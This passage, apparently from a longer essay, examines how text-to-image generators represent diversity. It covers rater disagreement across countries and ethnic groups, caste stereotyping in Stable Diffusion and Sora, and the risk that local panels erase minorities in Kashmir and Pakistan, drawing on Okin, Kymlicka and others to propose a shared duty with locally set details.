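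Raters from the same country often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.32 for how well pictures matched their prompts and 0.36 for overall scores. An appendix to *CulturalFrames* reports that men and women gave noticeably different scores in several countries, and that age groups also differed, though less so in Iran, South Africa and Canada.

Automatic metrics correlated poorly with these judgements. The best one for matching pictures to prompts, UnifiedReward, had a rank correlation of 0.31 with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between human raters was only 0.38, which limits how closely any single score can match their ratings. On picture quality, one specialised metric had a correlation of about zero.

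Training on human preferences seems to help. UnifiedReward's underlying model scored only 0.17 before that training, and Community Scorers also improved by learning from one community's ratings. But Nayak and colleagues generated only one picture per prompt with each model, so their ratings can't show how well any metric measures variety within a set.

### Differences between groups of viewers

People from different ethnic groups can also disagree about what a generator should show. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people how harmful they found 1,000 pairs of prompts and images. They recruited similar numbers from 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender, and called the resulting dataset DIVE. They didn't group raters by country, so a South Asian rater could have lived in Delhi or London.

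Groups of raters differed slightly in how harmful they judged the pictures to be. If a Black rater and a White rater judged the same picture, the chance that the Black rater would give the higher harm score was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. Overall agreement was low (alpha = 0.24), partly because the researchers had favoured pictures that earlier reviewers had disagreed about.

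Small differences can still change decisions. In simulated reviews of 450 pairs chosen for possible bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 pairs that panels of everyone else would pass.

Groups can also disagree about how much variety is enough. *Drawing the Diversity Line* (Danbold and Unzueta, 2020) reports seven studies in which members of dominant groups called an organisation diverse at lower levels of representation than other people did. In a US survey by the sociologist Janet Xu and her colleagues, participants agreed that a racial mix makes a neighbourhood diverse, but Asian, Black and Latino participants tended to see more diversity where their own group was the majority (Science News, *How perceptions of diversity vary by race and political views*). None of this research used generated images, but it suggests that the group people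 belong to can affect how diverse something looks to them, even when they agree on what diversity is.

| Study | What people judged | Disagreement it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Which of three people differs most | Which differences are noticeable |
| Kiden and colleagues | Pictures of their own country | What is in the picture, and what ought to be there |
| Nayak and colleagues | Whether pictures met stated and unstated expectations | What is in the picture, and what ought to be there |
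| Rastogi and colleagues | How harmful a picture is | What ought to be there |

Only Srinivasan's team had people in several countries compare the same sets of pictures for diversity, and it combined their answers in its results. Kiden's and Nayak's teams had people judge pictures of their own countries, so a low score from Japan could mean worse pictures or stricter raters. An experiment in the Valley, Jammu and Texas could show which explanation is right if judges in each place also scored the pictures of the other two places.

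## Whether local definitions protect local minorities

Judges in the Kashmir Valley know things about pictures of Kashmir that judges in Texas don't. But the people who speak for a community tend to come from its larger or more powerful part, and their definitions of diversity may leave out its minorities. A developer who replaces a list of groups written in California with one written in Srinagar or Lahore may only be changing which majority decides which groups to include.

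### One woman in four

This problem came up in the argument about women's dress at Qadri and colleagues' workshop in Pakistan. Some participants worried that pictures of women in traditional clothes made Pakistan look backward. PK-7, a young woman from Punjab, defended the pictures, saying a generator should show "the culture as opposed to a small minority of women". PK-11, a young man from southern Punjab, asked for a modern woman in one picture out of four.

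When PK-7 discussed a picture of a bazaar, she said she wouldn't expect to see a crop top there, "even though that is very me". She was willing to leave out a minority that seems to have included her.

Both had a reasonable point. PK-7 was thinking about what people wear in a particular place, and a picture of a bazaar where every fourth woman wore a crop top would mislead viewers. PK-11 compared the pictures with each other and saw no variety. The researchers don't report that the two agreed.

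A vote would probably have favoured the majority's preference, because minorities rarely have many seats. If a developer drew 11 people at random from the Valley, which is 96.4% Muslim, the chance that all of them would be Muslim is 0.964¹¹, or about 67%. Qadri's team didn't choose participants at random, and the Pakistani group included two transgender people. But all 37 across the three countries had at least a secondary education, and the published tables don't give their religion or caste.

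Including minority members on a panel may not help much if the panel averages its ratings. Suppose nine of 11 members rate pictures of women in Western clothes 2 out of 5, and the other two, 18% of the panel, rate them 5. The average is about 2.5, so a filter that keeps only pictures scoring at least 4 would discard them all.

### Majorities inside other majorities

Whether a group needs protection depends on which area counts as local. Muslims are the majority in the Kashmir Valley but a minority in India, while Hindus are a small minority in the Valley but 80% of India's population. Both groups can therefore have good reason to see themselves as a minority. Giving "the local community" control over images would give control to Muslims if "local" means the Valley and to Hindus if it means India as a whole.

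Drawing the boundary is also a political act in Kashmir. India and Pakistan both claim the whole of the former princely state of Jammu and Kashmir. Each governs part of it, and China governs another part. The workshops followed current control of the territory. IN-15, the participant from Kashmir, took part in India, while four participants from Gilgit and Gilgit-Baltistan, which Pakistan governs and India claims, took part in Pakistan. A developer who matched "a Kashmiri woman" to either country's population could appear to endorse that country's claim. It would be safer to use figures for the place named in the prompt and state which area they cover, without treating them as evidence about who should govern it.

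Population figures also don't show how a group became small. Most Kashmiri Pandits, the Valley's long-established Hindu community, left after an insurgency began around 1990 and militants killed some of them. Accounts of the exodus differ sharply, and the conflict killed many Muslims too. A target that matched the 2011 census would make the population after the exodus the standard for who should appear in pictures of Kashmir, so Pandits would rarely appear.

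### Caste in generated images

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, and lists of races and skin tones leave it out. In the traditional Hindu order, Brahmins (priests), Kshatriyas (rulers) and Vaishyas (traders) rank above Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom others once called untouchable, and Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples, fall outside the order.

Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, tested how Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts caste. Ghosh generated 100 pictures of "a person from India" and 100 for each caste label, then repeated this with "at work" added to the prompts. Software compared every picture in each caste set with every picture in the matching set without a caste label. The table gives the average cosine similarity of the 10,000 pairs in each comparison.

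| Label added to the prompt | Similarity to "a person from India" | Similarity when both are "at work" |
|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The model's default Indian looked much more like its high-caste Indians than its low-caste ones. At work, the default and high-caste people mostly sat at desks or on chairs, typing or writing. The people in the low-caste, Shudra, Adivasi and Dalit pictures laid bricks, carried wood or swept streets, and none did office work. Ghosh found no collared shirts in the 800 pictures with those four labels.

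The score of 0.37 for Dalits probably exaggerates the gap. The prompt asked for one person, but 81% of the pictures showed groups, often at what looked like protests, and a picture of a crowd will score low against a portrait regardless of caste. Adding "at work" to the prompt brought back pictures of one person and raised the score to 0.44, close to the scores for Shudras and Adivasis.

Later systems have similar problems. When MIT Technology Review tested OpenAI's video generator Sora in 2025, the prompt "a Brahmin job" produced light-skinned priests in white, and "a Dalit job" produced dark-skinned men in stained clothes with brooms. A set of images that mixed the two would do well on a skin-tone target while reproducing the caste hierarchy.

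ChatGPT tends to link upper-caste surnames such as Sharma and Iyer with engineers and professors, and Dalit names with dirt and danger, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. These associations could also affect generated images if a language model that has them revises the image prompts.

A general request for diversity may not correct the underrepresentation of local minorities. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues audited GPT-4 Turbo for caste and religion because earlier research had focused on identities such as race and gender. The model wrote more than 7,200 stories about events in India, such as weddings, and gave dominant groups far more than their share of them, even when the prompts encouraged diversity.

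Adding caste to the list of groups would help, but a list can't capture how people in a picture relate to each other. If every picture in a set showed one Brahmin and one Dalit, the castes would be balanced even if the Brahmin always sat on a chair and the Dalit on the floor. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, give the example of a household where a lower-caste helper may enter the home but not the kitchen. They used 16 names, some with surnames that signal a caste and some without, and had Gemini Flash 2.5 Image depict the people singly and in pairs as they ate, studied, prayed or worked. From the 1,536 pictures, they concluded that the model imposes a caste order even when neither a label nor a surname signals caste.

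Local reviewers might not notice any of this. Ghosh argues that Indians who study image generators are more likely to come from high castes, and that people who see themselves in the default images have little reason to question them. Ghosh also comes from a privileged caste and lists this as a limitation of the study.

Ghosh gives several reasons for caution about the obvious remedy, recruiting Dalit reviewers. The Dalits most able to take part are likely to be relatively educated and well off, and it is unfair to ask them to speak for all other Dalits. Some people hide their caste to avoid discrimination or violence. Data collected to improve pictures could also be used to train software to recognise caste from surnames, and employers could use that software against applicants when screening them.

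### Okin on women and group rights

Political philosophers have argued about similar problems since the 1990s, mostly in debates over group rights, which are legal powers that help a cultural or religious group preserve its way of life. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that anyone who claims such rights must make sure the group's women are consulted, and that elders or men alone shouldn't represent the group.

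One of Okin's examples was a Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims objected to the Hindu majority interfering in their law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that overturned the judgment. The act protected a national minority from the majority but harmed women within the minority. Indian courts have since restored much of the protection for divorced Muslim women, but Okin's point about who can be harmed by a group's autonomy still applies.

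Okin had a further reason for consulting women separately. In *Susan Okin Responds*, her reply to critics, she wrote that group rights often strengthen a group's existing hierarchies. Older women may defend customs that restricted their own lives, because their standing depends on having followed them. She therefore wanted to hear from young women in particular, though she didn't expect them to agree with one another. In France, some young Muslim women saw the headscarf as a positive statement of identity, while others felt their families had imposed it.

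PK-7, a woman between 18 and 24, is a good test of this advice because she argued for the majority's style of dress. Consulting young women separately wouldn't necessarily have produced PK-11's request, but it might have shown whether other women shared her view. Disagreement is also easier to handle in pictures than in law, because a set of four pictures can include both a woman in traditional dress and one in Western clothes, while a divorce law has to set one rule for everyone.

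Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objected that Okin judged minority cultures by the standards of Western liberal ones. Cheng, in *A Plea for Civility*, which she presented as an Asian woman's reply, challenged Okin's view that many minority groups are more patriarchal than the cultures around them. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, argued that a culture also gives people roots, meaning and a community, so its rights shouldn't depend solely or mainly on how it treats women. He also warned that a community under constant attack may unite defensively and lose the confidence to change.

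Parekh's warning is relevant to developers. If a company overrules a community's panel whenever it dislikes the result, people may stop taking part or defend the majority's view more firmly. Bhabha's objection is weaker against the complaints about generated pictures, because IN-15 and PK-11 were speaking about their own societies. Okin told her critics that she wanted to hear local voices of this kind.

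### Kymlicka's two kinds of protection

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of group rights. He supports many external protections, which limit outsiders' power over a group, for example by safeguarding its language or land. He opposes internal restrictions, which limit the freedom of the group's own members, for example by punishing those who reject its religion. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* quotes him as saying that external protections are "clearly justified" within a liberal egalitarian theory such as John Rawls's.

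This puts Kymlicka closer to Okin than their debate suggests. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, points out that he is just as critical as Okin when a group infringes its members' liberty. In her view, they disagree mainly about how common and serious such conflicts are. Researchers could partly settle this question for image generators by asking women, religious minorities and lower castes to choose pictures separately. They could then count how often the community's main panel had rejected those choices.

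The distinction works well for some rules about pictures. If Kashmiris could make a developer correct pictures that show them in another culture's clothes, that would be an external protection. If a Kashmiri panel could stop a Kashmiri woman from generating a picture of herself without a hijab, that would be an internal restriction.

Defaults are harder to classify. Suppose the panel lets users request a woman without a hijab but has the generator put every woman in one by default. No one has lost the freedom to dress or to generate pictures as they like, so the rule isn't clearly an internal restriction. But users who don't know to ask will never see a woman without a hijab. Kymlicka's distinction was designed to protect liberty, but minorities also need to be visible in generated pictures.

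An external protection can harm a minority even if it doesn't restrict anyone's beliefs or behaviour. Until 2019, Indian law let the state of Jammu and Kashmir reserve land ownership and government jobs for its permanent residents. Supporters saw this as protection for India's only Muslim-majority state. But under this arrangement the state largely confined the Valmikis, a Dalit community, to working as sweepers, the job it had brought their families from Punjab to do in 1957. Opponents of ending the arrangement feared losing land and self-government to outsiders, while the Indian government said ending it would extend equal rights. The Valmikis' position shows why a rule that protects a group from outsiders needs a separate check on whom it leaves out, though it doesn't settle whether the arrangement should have ended.

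Some liberals think it is enough if dissenters can leave their group, a view Parekh attributes to the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. Okin argued that people who find it harder to leave also have less influence while they stay, an idea she took from the economist Albert Hirschman. Leaving hardly helps with generated pictures, because a woman who moves from Srinagar to London will still see the same pictures of Kashmiri women.

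### Exporting pluralism and racial categories

Kymlicka's theory has local origins. In the Carnegie Council's *A Conversation with Will Kymlicka on the Challenges of Multiculturalism* (2014), he recalled a seminar where the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ronald Dworkin agreed that liberal equality couldn't justify collective rights for Quebecers and Aboriginal peoples. Kymlicka, a Canadian, found this disturbing because those rights were fundamental to his country.

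He later asked whether his answer would work elsewhere. In *Can Liberal Pluralism Be Exported?* (2001), which he edited with Magda Opalski, he proposed that Eastern European countries consider Western approaches to national minorities, such as self-government and official status for their languages. Writers from the region debated the idea. One obstacle was that governments often saw a minority as a possible ally of a hostile neighbour and treated its demands as a security threat. Another was that a majority with a history of foreign rule could still think of itself as the endangered group. Peetush (2003), in *Kymlicka, Multiculturalism, and Non-Western Nations*, questioned the use of a liberal framework for Aboriginal peoples' self-determination.

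These obstacles could explain why a policy fails in a particular country, but they don't show that its minorities have no valid claim. They suggest that a developer shouldn't copy the Canadian list of minorities or assume that the largest group will feel secure enough to share space in the pictures.

In *On the Cunning of Imperialist Reason* (1999), the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Loïc Wacquant argued that American universities and foundations spread categories that grew out of American history as if they applied everywhere. Their main example was Brazil, where people often describe colour along a continuum. In their view, researchers who divided Brazilians into black and white were imposing an American division. They particularly criticised *Orpheus and Power*, a book on Black politics in Brazil by the American political scientist Michael Hanchard.

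Bourdieu and Wacquant's argument fits the FairFace list well, given the list's roots in the American census. But critics thought the two had made a similar mistake. The historian John French replied in 2000 that they had misread Hanchard and overlooked Brazil's own research and activism on race. Hanchard (2003) argued that they treated nations as isolated from one another, although Black political movements had exchanged ideas across borders for generations. If Brazilian activists chose to use the category "Black" to fight discrimination, calling the category American could help those who denied that the discrimination existed.

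Dalit politics supports the critics. Ghosh notes that B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who helped write India's constitution, compared caste with racism in a letter to the American civil rights activist W. E. B. Du Bois, and that the Dalit Panthers took inspiration from the Black Panthers. A category's foreign origin is a reason to check whether it fits, but doesn't prove that it fits badly. A more useful test is whether the people in the category use it to describe their own situation.

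### Three claims about moral difference

Arguments about local standards often mix up three claims:

- Relativism is the claim that no standard is valid across cultures. What counts as good representation in Texas is good only by Texan standards.
- Pluralism is the claim that several values are sound but can conflict, with no single formula for ranking them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued this about values such as liberty and equality.
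- Context-sensitivity is the claim that one principle can require different actions in different places. A rule to keep every room at 20°C calls for heating in Oslo and cooling in Colombo.

Context-sensitivity is enough to explain IN-15's complaint, because the same principle can call for different images in different places. The principle could be that when a prompt leaves open who should appear, a generator shouldn't show one kind of person so often that others disappear. In Texas, that might mean adding Muslim women in hijabs, while in the Valley it would mean adding Muslim women without hijabs and women who aren't Muslim. She used the same idea of variety in both places and objected that the generator had applied it to the wrong population.

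Relativism would weaken IN-15's case. If each culture's standard were right for that culture, and the majority set that standard, then a Kashmiri majority that wanted a hijab in every picture couldn't be wrong. IN-15 would simply be at odds with her own culture. Anyone who wants to protect local minorities needs a standard by which local majorities can also be wrong.

Qadri and colleagues found that people in different places care about different features. A shared principle whose details vary by place would explain this as well as relativism would. Their finding therefore doesn't establish relativism, though their view that no fact settles what a generator should show can sound like it.

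IN-15's complaint also partly fits pluralism. Making Kashmiri Muslims visible to other Indians has value, and so does showing the variety within Kashmir. Pictures of Muslim women without hijabs do both, so IN-15's request for them involves no conflict. A picture of a Hindu or Sikh woman does take the place of one of a Muslim woman, but the loss is small, since replacing one picture in a set of four would still leave three of Muslim women.

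The Pakistani dispute is a clearer case of pluralism. PK-7 wanted the pictures to show what was typical, and PK-11 wanted them to include people who weren't typical. Both aims are sound, but four pictures can't fully satisfy both. The two participants came from the same province, so this kind of conflict doesn't depend on cultural difference.

Context-sensitivity also can't resolve some disagreements. If someone in the Valley thinks a proper Kashmiri woman always covers her head, and that pictures should teach this, they reject the principle of variety itself. IN-15's testimony doesn't show how common such views are.

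### A shared duty with local details

One compromise would give every developer a duty not to erase groups, but let people in each place decide which groups matter there and how often each should appear. Minorities would have a guaranteed say in those decisions. Okin quoted a similar arrangement from the program of action of the 1995 women's conference in Beijing, under which states should keep national and religious differences in mind but all have a duty to protect human rights.

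For image generators, this could work in four steps:

1. People from the place list the differences that matter there, such as religion, dress or caste.
2. Members of smaller or less powerful groups meet separately and can add to the list.
3. A wider local panel proposes how often each group should appear, subject to a minimum that applies everywhere.
4. The developer publishes the result, tests it on sets of pictures and reopens the list at fixed intervals.

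Suppose the main panel for the Valley wants 97 of every 100 pictures of "a Kashmiri woman" to show Muslim women in hijabs and three to show Muslim women without them. If Hindu and Sikh women join the list and each group must appear in at least five pictures, then at least 15 of the 100 must show women from the three smaller groups. The chance that a random set of four pictures includes at least one of these women rises from about 11% under the panel's proposal to about 48% (1 − 0.85⁴).

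In the Pakistani dispute, the duty would rule out showing no women in Western clothes, but local people would still have to argue over whether the figure should be five in a hundred or PK-11's 25. They could also set a lower figure for a bazaar than for a university, which would meet much of PK-7's concern about place.

If the guaranteed say is a reserved seat, someone from the minority will be present, but the rest of the panel can still outvote that person. A veto is stronger, but it would let one group block pictures of everyone else. A right to add pictures without removing other people's is probably the best choice, because it keeps a group from disappearing without giving it control over the rest. Its main weakness is that groups can keep asking for additions until the minimum shares fill the whole set.

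It is also hard to know when to stop dividing groups. Sikh women in the Valley may differ over caste, age or dress, and Singh and colleagues note that caste exists among South Asian Muslims and Christians as well as Hindus. A developer can't give every subgroup its own panel. It could prioritize groups that have faced exclusion and those missing from the existing pictures, but people would disagree about which groups qualify.

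Counting people in images doesn't work for caste, because a Dalit lawyer in an office may look like any other lawyer. Making her caste visible could require the kind of stereotype that Ghosh found. A better test would give a generator prompts that differ only in the surname and compare the jobs, homes and clothes it draws. The generator fails if it draws people with Dalit surnames with brooms and people with Brahmin surnames at desks. Testers should keep the names private, as Singh and colleagues did, because real people have those names and others could use the results against them.

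### Is the shared duty itself a Western idea?

Critics could say that the duty not to erase groups is a more modest form of a Western liberal value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses multiculturalism as an ideal for Western liberal democracies, where its supporters reject the expectation that minorities will assimilate. A society that values unity or modesty more than visibility may not share this ideal, and some religious communities don't want any pictures of people.

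India's history is good evidence that people outside the West also value minority representation. Indian law reserves a share of government jobs and university places for historically disadvantaged groups, and Ghosh reports that the Mandal Commission's work led to a combined share of 49.5%. Some Indians oppose these quotas, but the idea that a minority needs a guaranteed share is well established there, and Dalits such as Ambedkar fought for it. Ghosh suggests that developers should consider this tradition when deciding what fairness means in India, instead of importing a Western definition.

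The duty also requires less agreement than a worldwide list of groups, because people can accept it without agreeing on whether race matters more than caste or whether a hijab is good or bad. A group that doesn't want to appear in pictures could ask a developer to leave it out of the defaults, and doing so wouldn't be erasure in the relevant sense. But the developer would need to hear from the group's members, including its women, since the request might come only from its leaders.

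The duty is still not neutral. People who believe that dissenters don't belong to their culture will see it as interference, and for them it is. Leaving the decision to the majority isn't neutral either, because it favors the majority over people like IN-15.
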